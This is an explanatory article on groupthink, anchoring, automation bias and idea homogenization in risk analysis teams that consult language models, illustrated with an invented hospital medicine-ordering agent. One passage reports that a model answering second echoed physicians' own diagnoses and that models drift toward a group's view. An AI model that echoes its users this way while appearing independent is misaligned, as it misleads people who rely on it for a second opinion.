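# AI assistance and groupthink in risk analysis teams

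## Groupthink and the work of a risk analysis team

A risk analysis team judges in advance what could go wrong with a plan or a machine, how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do. Hospitals set up such teams before they bring in new equipment, and so do banks, airlines and the companies that build AI systems. The members usually come from several professions because no one person knows all the ways a complicated system can fail. They have to deliver a single judgement, and they can agree on it too early. Groupthink is the best-known name for that failure. The psychologist Irving Janis launched the theory in his 1971 article *Groupthink*, where he used the word for what happens when a close-knit group's drive for agreement overrides its appraisal of the alternatives.

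Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI systems trained on text that answer in text. A team can use one at every stage of its work, to draft a list of failures, produce objections to the list or suggest a probability. If all the members consult the same model, they may come up with the same ideas, but the model may also list a danger that none of them had thought of. Which effect is stronger depends on both the AI and how groups behave, which psychologists had studied for decades before language models existed.

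### The four steps

In one invented case, a hospital plans to use an AI agent to order its medicines. The agent, a program that acts on its own as well as answering questions, will read stock levels and prescriptions and place orders with suppliers. Six specialists have to assess it before it goes live: a pharmacist, a ward nurse, a doctor, a software engineer, a security specialist and the hospital's risk manager, who chairs the team.

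The team begins by listing scenarios. A scenario describes a sequence of events that could lead to harm, in enough detail to assess. For example, "The usual strength of a drug runs out, the agent orders the same drug at twice the strength, and a patient gets a double dose" is specific enough, but "The agent makes a mistake" is too vague. The team then discusses the list, merging some entries, removing others and asking what would have to happen for each to come true. Next, members estimate how likely and how severe each remaining scenario is, and combine their six estimates into one judgement. They might average the figures, talk until everyone can accept one, or let the chair decide.

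Many teams rank scenarios by multiplying likelihood by severity. If the wrong-strength order has a 2 per cent chance in a given year and would harm ten patients, the expected harm is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 patients a year. A scenario that nobody wrote down, or that the team dropped because the chair thought it far-fetched, counts as zero, however carefully the team estimates the other probabilities.

### Janis's theory

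Janis wanted to know how groups of able, experienced people had made decisions that soon looked foolish. He read the records of American foreign-policy failures, including the unpreparedness at Pearl Harbor and the escalation in Vietnam, and found friendly meetings with very little criticism. He argued that members of a close group stop looking for faults in whatever the leader or the majority favours because they have absorbed the group's norms, not because they fear punishment, and that they often don't notice they have stopped. Agreement protects their morale while they share responsibility for something serious.

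In his 1972 book, Irving Janis identified cohesion as the main cause of groupthink. The other causes he listed were isolation from outsiders, a leader who promotes a preferred answer, and the lack of a methodical procedure for deciding. His 1982 revision added similarity of outlook among the members, stress from an outside threat, and low self-esteem, as Esser recounts in *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (1998).

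Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members think the group invulnerable and take its morality for granted. They explain warnings away and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They keep their own doubts quiet, read other people's silence as agreement, and pressure anyone who objects. Some appoint themselves "mindguards", his word for members who keep unwelcome information from reaching the leader.

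His best-known case is the Bay of Pigs, the failed landing of an American-backed brigade of Cuban exiles in April 1961. President Kennedy's advisers accepted the Central Intelligence Agency's assumptions that obsolete bombers could destroy Cuba's air force in a surprise attack, that a small brigade could hold a beachhead and that America's role would stay secret. None of them questioned the planners about the strength of the Cuban forces. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, then a White House adviser, had set out strong objections in a memorandum but said little in the meetings, which he later described as having "a curious atmosphere of assumed consensus". The president's brother took Schlesinger aside and told him not to push the matter. When Kennedy went round the table for votes at the most important meeting, he did not call on Schlesinger.

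Eighteen months later, largely the same men handled the Cuban missile crisis well, which Janis attributed to changes in procedure. He drew nine recommendations from that crisis and from the planning of the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to post-war Europe. The leader should withhold any preference at the start and ask every member to act as a critic. Separate groups under different leaders should work on the same question, and a single group should sometimes split in two and compare results. Members should discuss the group's thinking with trusted colleagues, and outside experts should come in to challenge it. One member should play devil's advocate, arguing against the emerging view regardless of personal belief. Where a rival is involved, the group should spend considerable time on warning signals and write alternative scenarios of the rival's intentions. After a provisional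 decision, it should hold a "second-chance" meeting to air all remaining doubts. He admitted that these steps take time, which a crisis may not allow, and that open criticism can leave people hurt and angry.

### What later tests support

The theory spread much faster than the evidence for it. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies over 25 years. None supported the whole sequence from causes through symptoms to defective decisions, and few of the experiments produced worse decisions. Aldag and Fuller, the model's most prominent critics, compared it to Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which was also widely accepted but then gained little empirical support.

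Some parts of Janis's theory of groupthink have held up better than others. The eleven laboratory studies that Esser reviewed gave the most support to his claim about leadership. Groups whose leader pushed a solution generally brought up fewer facts and proposed fewer alternatives. In a 1985 experiment by Carrie Leana, such groups went along with the leader's choice even though their members privately agreed with it less. There was less evidence on decision procedures, but it mostly supported the theory. Cohesion, which Janis considered the most important cause, was poorly supported. Leana found more self-censorship in groups that lacked cohesion, and a pooled analysis of nine experiments found no overall relation between cohesion and the quality of decisions. Esser leaves the question open because the experiments may have created the wrong kind of cohesion. Strangers who spend a few minutes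 discussing what they have in common may not come to feel that they are a group.

The historical cases also have problems. Janis knew how each had ended before he looked for symptoms of groupthink. Documents released since then suggest that Kennedy judged the Cuban plan largely by the political damage it could do him. If so, group loyalty explains less of the decision. Clark McCauley, whose reanalysis Esser summarises, concluded that the Bay of Pigs advisers complied in public without believing in the plan, whereas Janis had described people who came to believe in it. This difference affects which remedies would work, because a secret ballot would have revealed Schlesinger's doubts but cannot reveal doubts that people have already talked themselves out of.

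It is unclear how much of this applies to six people reviewing ordering software. Janis had in mind the stressed, emotional thinking that decisions about war provoke, which The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes as "hot" cognition. A scheduled safety review is usually calmer. Nothing in the experiments suggests that the specialists should like one another less, but there is decent evidence that the chair should not open the meeting by saying that the agent looks safe.

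The narrower idea of premature consensus survives the criticism of groupthink. Premature consensus is agreement that a group reaches before it has examined the alternatives or pooled what its members know. An observer can look for it in the minutes of a meeting without judging the group's morale or loyalty. Three processes that lead to it have much firmer experimental support than Janis's full model.

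### Conformity, shared knowledge and polarization

Conformity can lead people to repeat a group's wrong answer. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch sat one unsuspecting student among six to eight others who were secretly working for him. Everyone said aloud which of three lines matched a reference line, and in certain rounds Asch's helpers all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 unsuspecting students answered wrongly in 36.8 per cent of those rounds. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in Bern with 202 usable participants. The error rate was 33 per cent among those whose pay did not depend on their answers, and offering one Swiss franc for each correct answer lowered it to 25 per cent. The helpers also gave unanimous answers to five political questions. On average, the share of participants who said yes was 38 percentage points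 higher when the helpers had said yes than when they had said no.

The participants were students among strangers, judging line lengths they could see for themselves. A specialist can't see the yearly chance of a wrong-strength order, so one who gives way to colleagues on that question may quite sensibly be treating their opinions as evidence. (Conformity differs from anchoring, in which the first figure a person sees pulls a later estimate toward it, even without a majority.) Franzen and Mader describe an earlier experiment with 90 people in which a reward for accuracy roughly halved conformity on an easy task but increased it on a hard one. The sample was small, but if the result holds, reminding a risk team how much is at stake will not by itself make its members more independent.

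A group can also agree too early without any pressure, because its members talk about what they all already know. Psychologists test for this with a hidden profile, a task in which a group can find the best option only if members share facts that no one else has. The double dose in the invented hospital has the same structure. The pharmacist knows that the supplier offers a double-strength version when the usual one runs out. The engineer knows that the agent matches products by name and ignores concentration. The nurse knows that staff on a busy ward set the infusion pump from habit. Each fact sounds minor, and the team can see the scenario only by combining all three.

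Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, ran the original experiment. Students in groups of four chose among three fictitious candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. When every member had read everything, 83 per cent of the 18 groups chose A. In 38 other groups, each member saw only two of A's good points but all four of A's bad ones. Only 18 per cent of those groups chose A, although the four members together held the complete profile and could have rebuilt it by talking.

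Part of the explanation is that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. Suppose that each person who knows a fact has an independent chance *p* of mentioning it. If *n* people know it, the chance that it comes up at all is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.3, a fact that all six hospital specialists know has an 88 per cent chance of entering the discussion, against 30 per cent for a fact that only the pharmacist knows. Stasser and Titus add that people tend to recall and mention facts that favour the option they already prefer. After the discussion, participants in the groups with divided information remembered more good points about the winning candidate, most of which they had read beforehand, but hardly any more of the bad points that their colleagues could have told them.

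The researchers had expected early disagreement to help, and in some groups they arranged the facts so that members would split between the two weaker candidates. This made no difference. All seven of the groups that found A despite the divided information happened to include at least two members who favoured A from the start. Lively argument may therefore not be enough, since people can argue hard over two options without sharing the facts that favour a third.

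Group polarization is the tendency of group members who lean one way before a discussion to lean further that way afterwards. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie brought together 63 citizens from two cities in Colorado, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group contained people from only one city. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative.

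Jury awards are closer to risk estimates than political opinions are, because jurors have to put a number on how bad something was. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members. The juries' awards were systematically higher than the amount their median member had favoured before discussion, apparently because arguments for a higher award persuade more easily than arguments for a lower one. When juries instead rated punishment severity on a scale, discussion pushed high ratings up and low ratings down. Discussion may therefore shift a risk team's severity estimates differently depending on whether the team uses sums of money or a five-point scale, though none of the jurors were risk specialists.

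### Three separate questions

Discussion in the Colorado experiment made the members of each group more alike, but it also moved the two cities further apart. The mock juries show something similar. Each had to settle on one figure, yet Schkade and colleagues found that deliberation increased the erratic differences in dollar awards. Whether the members of one team become more alike is therefore a separate question from whether different teams do.

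Accuracy is a third question, and its answer does not follow from the other two. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 online groups of three a hidden-profile task in which they had to choose the best of three job candidates. In some groups, a language model that did not know the right answer summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and raised alternatives. Those groups exchanged about 60 per cent more messages of agreement than groups without the model, and the share that agreed on the right candidate rose from 32.6 to 56.5 per cent. More agreement can result from people pooling their facts, so signs of convergence alone do not show that a group has decided badly.

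AI can improve a team's estimate and increase debate within the team while making different teams err in the same direction, as some invented figures show. Suppose three hospitals assess the same ordering agent, and the true yearly chance of a wrong-strength order is 10 per cent. Without AI, their teams estimate 4, 9 and 17 per cent. They miss by 4.7 percentage points on average, but their errors cancel out, so the mean estimate is exactly 10 per cent. When all three teams consult the same language model, they estimate 5, 6 and 7 per cent. Their average error falls slightly, to 4 points, and members of each team may have argued more because the model's list gave them more to discuss. But the mean estimate is now 6 per cent because all three teams underestimated the risk.

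Researchers call this growing similarity among different people's outputs homogenization, and it can occur even when each output gets better. No single hospital would notice it, and a regulator who compared the three reports might well mistake their close agreement for independent confirmation.

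## Whether people or the AI should answer first

The three hospitals' estimates came out alike because every team had consulted the same model. A model's influence on a team also depends on when the members see its answer. The risk manager could send all six specialists a language model's list of dangers, with a probability for each, before the meeting about the ordering agent. The manager could instead hold the list back until everyone has written down a view. Or the specialists and the model could work separately, with both results sealed until they are complete and the team can compare them.

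### Anchoring and automation bias

In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring, the pull of a first figure on later estimates. They had found that even an irrelevant number could have this effect. If the hospital's engineer would have put the yearly chance of a wrong-strength order at 10 per cent, but reads the model's figure of 2 per cent first and settles on 4, the engineer has anchored on the model's figure.

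Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without the scrutiny it needs (a commission error) or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it (an omission error). If the model's list leaves out infusion pumps and the nurse therefore never mentions them, the team has made an omission error. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) treats anchoring on a machine's advice as one form of automation bias. Omission errors probably matter more to a risk team, since a scenario that nobody lists is treated as having zero risk, but most of the experiments measure commission errors, which are easier to count.

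### Measuring the pull of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far advice moves a person:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the pharmacist expects that a failure of the agent would disrupt the supply of medicines for 60 days. The model's estimate is 40 days, and the pharmacist's final answer is 48. The weight is (48 − 60) / (40 − 60) = −12 / −20 = 0.6, so the pharmacist moved 60 per cent of the way towards the model's estimate. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted it in full.

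The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, because the formula divides by zero, and it is erratic when the two nearly match. The weight can also be negative if people move away from the advice, or above 1 if they overshoot it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, a 2026 forecasting experiment, left out rounds in which the advice and the first estimate were less than five units apart, and cut off values outside the range from 0 to 1. With those adjustments, it reports average weights of 0.41 for advice from a personal AI and 0.44 for advice from a human expert. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average of about 0.3 in older research on advice, and 0.54 for general practitioners who received an AI's estimates of cancer risk.

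Giving the model's estimate a high weight does not prove bias. If the disruption lasts 45 days, the pharmacist's move from 60 to 48 cut the error from 15 days to 3, but if it lasts 65 days, the same move raised the error from 5 days to 17. The best weight depends on how accurate the pharmacist and the model usually are. Let *a* be the typical size of the pharmacist's errors and *b* that of the model's. If the errors are independent and neither set is consistently high or low, the best weight is *a*² / (*a*² + *b*²). If both are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the model's errors are typically half as large as the pharmacist's, it is 0.8, and a pharmacist who moves only 30 per cent of the way towards the model's estimate is giving it too little weight.

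To find bias, researchers have to know when the advice was right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was correct in 75 per cent of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5 per cent of all trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. They could tell right advice from wrong to some extent, rejecting about 39 per cent of the wrong advice and 28 per cent of the right advice. Richer displays and explanations changed how often participants followed the AI but did not make them better at spotting its mistakes.

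Agreement with a model is also weak evidence of reliance on it, because the person may already have held the same view. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a measure that avoids this problem, the switch fraction, which is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's. It suits lists of scenarios, which may have no numbers to put into the weight of advice formula. Both measures require people to answer once before they see the model's output.

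### Experts who receive wrong advice

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

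The AI reduced the experts' typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it. The researchers also checked which side of 25 per cent each estimate fell on, because one kind of DNA test needs at least that share of tumour cells. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgements, about 7 per cent, an expert moved from the correct side to the wrong one after seeing a mistaken AI estimate. In 29, a correct AI estimate moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one. The AI therefore improved estimates on average but did slightly more harm than good at the threshold where a decision changes. Risk teams often use such thresholds, for example when a hospital refuses any system with more than a 1 per cent yearly chance of serious harm.

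Some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. Experts sometimes change their minds when they look again after two weeks, and no group judged the images twice without the AI.

Experts gave the AI's advice more weight under the ten-second countdown. The average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a variant of weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1. Wrong reversals were no more frequent under time pressure, at 19 in each half of the data, but their average error grew from 19 to 28 percentage points. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. A ten-second countdown only roughly approximates the pressure of a crowded agenda, but a chair might still avoid handing out the model's figures in the last few minutes of a meeting.

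*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a much larger effect in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. These figures cover only the cases with wrong advice, whereas the pathologists' 7 per cent is a share of all assisted judgements. A run of correct answers may make people more likely to accept a wrong one.

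Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians. Those physicians scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the physicians given sound advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

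Wrong information from any source might have had the same effect. The trial shows that bad advice harms the performance of trained doctors even when they can ignore it. But no group received the same errors from a textbook or a colleague, so the trial does not show that doctors defer to machines in particular.

A breast-screening study gives some reason to doubt that people defer more to an AI than to a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists checked first readings by either an AI or another radiologist. Their odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. The final decisions were still less accurate when the AI read first, but the AI's own readings had also been less accurate. The finding that forecasters gave a personal AI and a human expert nearly the same weight supports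 the same doubt. For a risk team, the special danger of a model may lie less in how much each member trusts it than in how many members it reaches, since a mistaken list circulated by the chair reaches everyone before any of the six members has spoken.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95 per cent confidence interval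 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial cannot separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The light also works only if the other models detect the mistake. They were unlikely to repeat errors that researchers had inserted by hand, but a mistake that all the models make would get a green light.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A specialist who has no basis for estimating the chance of a wrong-strength order ought to write that down, so that the team looks for data before agreeing on a figure. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that access to a model makes such admissions rare. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They chose questions that their model almost always got wrong, so that following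 its advice could not count as sensible delegation.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while people who could consult the model declined 6 per cent. In a replication, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. In a later experiment, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. When no money was at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5 to 9.2 per cent across the experiments that scored accuracy, so some people must have given up answers they would have got right on their own.

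Financial incentives helped a little. When participants earned ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten for a wrong one, they asked the model for advice less often and were right more often, but they still declined far fewer questions than people without AI. In the last experiment, participants saw the model's advice without asking for it, as a team might if its chair circulated a model's list. In the version without payments, the share of declined questions fell from 35 to 1 per cent.

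Marcoccia and colleagues did not test a model that is usually right, and with such a model fewer "don't know" answers could be an improvement. They also used film trivia, which is very different from safety analysis. But *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) also found that people became more confident on every task after consulting a panel of three AI advisers. A risk manager who treats specialists' confidence as a sign of knowledge should therefore ask how confident they are before they see the model's output.

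### Diagnosis with the AI first or second

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders. Seventy American physicians, 39 of them still in specialist training, had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Twenty-seven of them saw a customised GPT-4 system's analysis before they answered. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary reference works, and then pasted the case and their answers into the system. For both groups, the system also compared the physician's reasoning with its own, and physicians could question it before submitting. Two doctors scored the answers without knowing which group had written them.

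Physicians scored 85 per cent with the AI first, 82 per cent with the AI second and 75 per cent without AI. There was no separate group without AI, and the 75 per cent comes from the AI-second group's first answers. The gap between the two orders could easily be chance. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 points in favour of AI first, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points.

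Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16) than those who answered first on what the researchers call actionable decisions, which are the final diagnosis and the next steps. Physicians who answered first still learned from the AI. After they saw its analysis, their scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Anchoring may explain the lead. Everett and colleagues suspect that physicians are swayed more by the AI's conclusions when they see them before they have finished thinking, and cite a similar effect in *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists. The AI alone scored 87 per cent in the new trial, so physicians usually benefited from being swayed. People who have already committed to an answer may be harder to sway. In an exploratory analysis of 27 participants, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in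 AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence in a first answer, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of adopting the AI's answer by about 42 per cent. The effect held after adjusting for whether the AI was right.

The AI-second group may also have received worse advice, because the physicians' answers seem to have influenced the AI's analysis. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. They then checked 58 cases, 29 from each group. When the AI answered second, its analysis contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases. When it answered first, its analysis contained all three diagnoses that a physician had given for the same case in 3 per cent. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52 and 24 per cent.

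The sample is small and the researchers chose the check after the trial, but the gap is wide and the mechanism is plausible. A language model processes the whole message together, so telling it to disregard part of the message does not hide that part. A person's answer can therefore anchor the model's, as well as the reverse. A physician who pastes in three diagnoses and gets the same three back may mistake them for an independent second opinion. Models' answers also tend to shift toward a group's view, which matters when a team asks a model to argue against the team's view.

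The results carry over to risk teams only in part. The physicians worked alone on tidy written cases, and GPT-4 is several generations old. Stronger models make a better case for letting the AI lead, at least where someone can check its record. Medical Economics reports on a 2026 essay in the journal JAMA which argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms people and AI together. Nobody has a comparable record for assessments of hospital ordering agents. Serious failures are rare, each hospital works differently, and a good safeguard may prevent the event that would have tested the estimate. The team cannot tell whether its model deserves a weight of 0.8 or 0.2. (Forecasting questions with known outcomes offer better evidence on assisted estimates.)

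### Sealed answers

Keeping both answers hidden until each has been recorded prevents either from anchoring the other. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a simple version of this for yes-or-no decisions. One person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides.

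Suppose, for example, that people are right 70 per cent of the time and the AI 80 per cent, with independent errors, and that a second person settles disagreements. The first person and the AI are both right in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 per cent of cases. Only the person is right in 14 per cent and only the AI in 24 per cent, and the second person settles 70 per cent of each group correctly. The total is 56 + 9.8 + 16.8 = 82.6 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the AI alone.

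The usual arrangement, in which one person receives the AI's advice and then decides, does worse because people resist good advice. Berger and colleagues found that people whose first answer was wrong adopted correct advice in only 34 per cent of cases. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 80 per cent of the time. At those rates, the person in the example would be right in 75.4 per cent of cases (56 + 11.2 + 8.2).

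The actual advantage is smaller, because the same cases are often hard for both people and AI. Berger and colleagues re-analysed more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. The sealed method was more accurate than AI advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. In disagreements, the second person sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47 per cent of the time when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, the sealed method was about 12 percentage points less accurate than ordinary advice. It still did better overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases.

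These figures come from combining judgements that people had already made alone, so no real team worked this way. A risk team also has a harder task than choosing between yes and no. Two lists of scenarios can differ in dozens of places, and an entry that appears on only one list may be a mistake or the most valuable find of the exercise. The team would have to discuss such entries, whereas Berger's method would only put them to a casting vote. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye images, also notes that arbitration can correct an AI's errors only when the human readers do not share them. Similarly, if the specialists' list and the model's list both omit the double dose, comparing them will not reveal it.

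### What each order costs

Showing the model's answer first is the quickest option, but the team loses whatever the specialists would have thought of alone. In the diagnosis trial, cases took an average of 631 seconds with the AI first and 688 with it second, though that difference was not statistically clear. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, show that people may not notice the model's influence. They gave 278 participants AI summaries and customer reviews of products, in varying order. The summaries swayed opinions more when they came first, while the reviews had a similar influence in either position. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even where the summary had moved them more, so asking specialists whether the model influenced them is a poor check.

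When people answer first, the hospital needs six separate pieces of work before anyone sees the model's list, and confident specialists may then dismiss good advice from the model. But the team is more likely to write down the nurse's habit with the infusion pump and the pharmacist's knowledge of the supplier. If someone pastes the specialists' answers into the conversation before asking for the model's opinion, that opinion is no longer independent.

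Sealed comparison adds work, because the team must settle differences. In Berger's datasets, about a fifth to a half of the cases needed the second person. The method also requires discipline, because one specialist who has tried the model at home can bring its answers into the discussion. The extra hours seem worthwhile for a system that can harm patients, because the team has no track record to justify deferring to the model. For a minor software update, a quick review of the model's list may be enough.

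The three orders also leave different traces, which matter to anyone who later has to judge how the team reached its answer.

| Order | What the records hold | Signs of failure | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | The model's output and the team's final answer | The final list keeps the model's entries and wording, and the estimates sit close to its figures | What the specialists would have written alone |
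| People first | First answers, the model's output and final answers | Weights stay near 0 or near 1 regardless of the arguments, or the model's list repeats what the specialists typed in | Whether the model would have answered differently without their input |
| Sealed, then compared | Two separate sets of answers and a decision on each difference | Differences disappear without a written reason, or nearly all go the same way | Mistakes that the specialists and the model share |

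The risk manager can test whether the model was echoing the specialists by giving it the original case file in a new conversation, without their answers. If its list changes a great deal, its earlier agreement gave their answers little support. But one rerun is weak evidence, because Everett and colleagues found that the same case could produce different recommendations in different physicians' sessions. Several reruns would show how much the list varies by chance.

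## How AI suggestions make ideas more alike

A language model's ideas vary from one session to the next, but much less than ideas from different people do. For *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) asked 99 people for ten fitness-product ideas each and collected ten ideas from GPT-4o in each of 99 separate sessions. They sorted every idea by the area of fitness it served, the psychological need it met and the form of the product. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations of these three attributes, compared with 89 for GPT-4o's.

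When specialists each consult the same AI model in private, they draw on a narrower pool of ideas than they may realise, and their ideas can start to become more alike at the first step of the team's work.

### Why one model gives many people similar ideas

People come up with different ideas partly because each person knows only a small part of all there is to know. Deng and colleagues imagine a birdwatcher who proposes a hiking app that follows migration routes, and a sedentary software engineer who proposes turning workouts into a game. For the same reason, the pharmacist in the invented hospital thinks of suppliers and the nurse thinks of pumps.

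Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection written by millions of people, including pharmacists and engineers. The resulting probabilities blend all these writers, which blurs the divisions between professions. A general question such as "What could go wrong?" therefore tends to bring up whatever is common in the whole collection.

Developers then train the model further, using people's preferences. Raters compare answers, developers combine their judgments into a single measure, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well on it. An unusual suggestion that one rater loves and four find confusing will usually lose to one that all five find acceptable.

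Deng and colleagues suspect that this tuning has made newer models' ideas less varied. They compared groups of ten people or ten model sessions, using only the first idea from each. The people's ideas covered about 14 of 28 possible categories, GPT-4o's about 9, and the much newer GPT-5.6's about 4. The researchers did not test their explanation, but these results give no reason to expect the problem to fade as models improve.

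Users add to the effect by asking similar questions. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that people in one set of experiments often typed similar prompts into ChatGPT. If six specialists paste the same project description into the same model and ask for the project's risks, the model samples all six answers from the same probabilities.

Early ideas also influence later ones, because a model generates each item on a list based partly on the items before it. If the first scenario is a late delivery, several more delivery problems may follow. People get stuck in the same way. Deng and colleagues found almost no difference between people and GPT-4o in this respect, with each further idea adding about one new category out of a possible three. The model's disadvantage came from the ideas its sessions started with.

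### Two ways to measure similarity

Researchers usually measure homogenization by average semantic similarity or by the number of distinct ideas. For the first, a program turns each idea into an embedding, a long row of numbers that places texts with related meanings close together. The similarity of two embeddings **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

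The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two rows and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the rows. If each idea has only two numbers, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.6, and identical ideas have a similarity of 1. Researchers then average the similarity over all pairs of ideas. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* ideas, so 20 scenarios give 190 comparisons.

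For the second measure, someone groups ideas that mean the same thing and counts the groups. This is closer to what a risk team needs, since the team wants every serious danger on its list, whereas a product team may need only one good idea. But the count depends on the sorter's judgment, such as whether "wrong strength" and "wrong package size" are one scenario or two.

Embeddings are quick and need no such decisions, but they respond to wording as well as meaning. In an example from Deng and colleagues, two pieces of human advice about eating fruit say nearly the same thing but have a similarity score of only 0.37. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, both suggested by the model, score 0.71 because their descriptions both mention sensors, tracking and an app. The gap between people and the model was two to three times as large by one embedding measure as by category counts. For a risk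 team, "The agent orders twice the usual strength" and "The agent orders half the usual strength" would probably score as near-duplicates, although the first error could poison a patient and the second could leave an infection untreated.

Varied wording can also hide similar content. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* that language models make the wording of texts more varied but their ideas more alike. They tested this on personal statements by 372,793 college applicants. If they are right, a chair who sees six differently worded lists should still check how many separate dangers they contain.

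### Longer lists, smaller pool

Each specialist's list can grow while the team's pooled list shrinks. In the invented figures below, six specialists each work alone first, then start from the model's suggestions.

| | Working alone | Starting from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios on each list | 5 | 8 |
| Of these, on everyone's list | 2 | 7 |
| Of these, on that member's list only | 3 | 1 |
| Entries on all six lists together | 30 | 48 |
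| Distinct scenarios in the pool | 2 + 6 × 3 = 20 | 7 + 6 × 1 = 13 |

When they use the model, all six specialists keep the same five suggestions and the two scenarios that everyone would have listed anyway. Three of the five suggestions are dangers that nobody on the team had thought of, and the other two would have been on somebody's list. But because the list already looks complete, each specialist adds only one scenario that nobody else lists, so the team gains three scenarios and loses ten that its members would otherwise have listed.

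None of the six would notice, since each has a longer list than before and nobody wrote down the ten missing scenarios. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski found something similar in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models* (2024), which compared ChatGPT with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with creative prompts. Each person's own ideas were about equally varied with either aid, but ideas from different people overlapped more when they used ChatGPT.

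### Stories and toys

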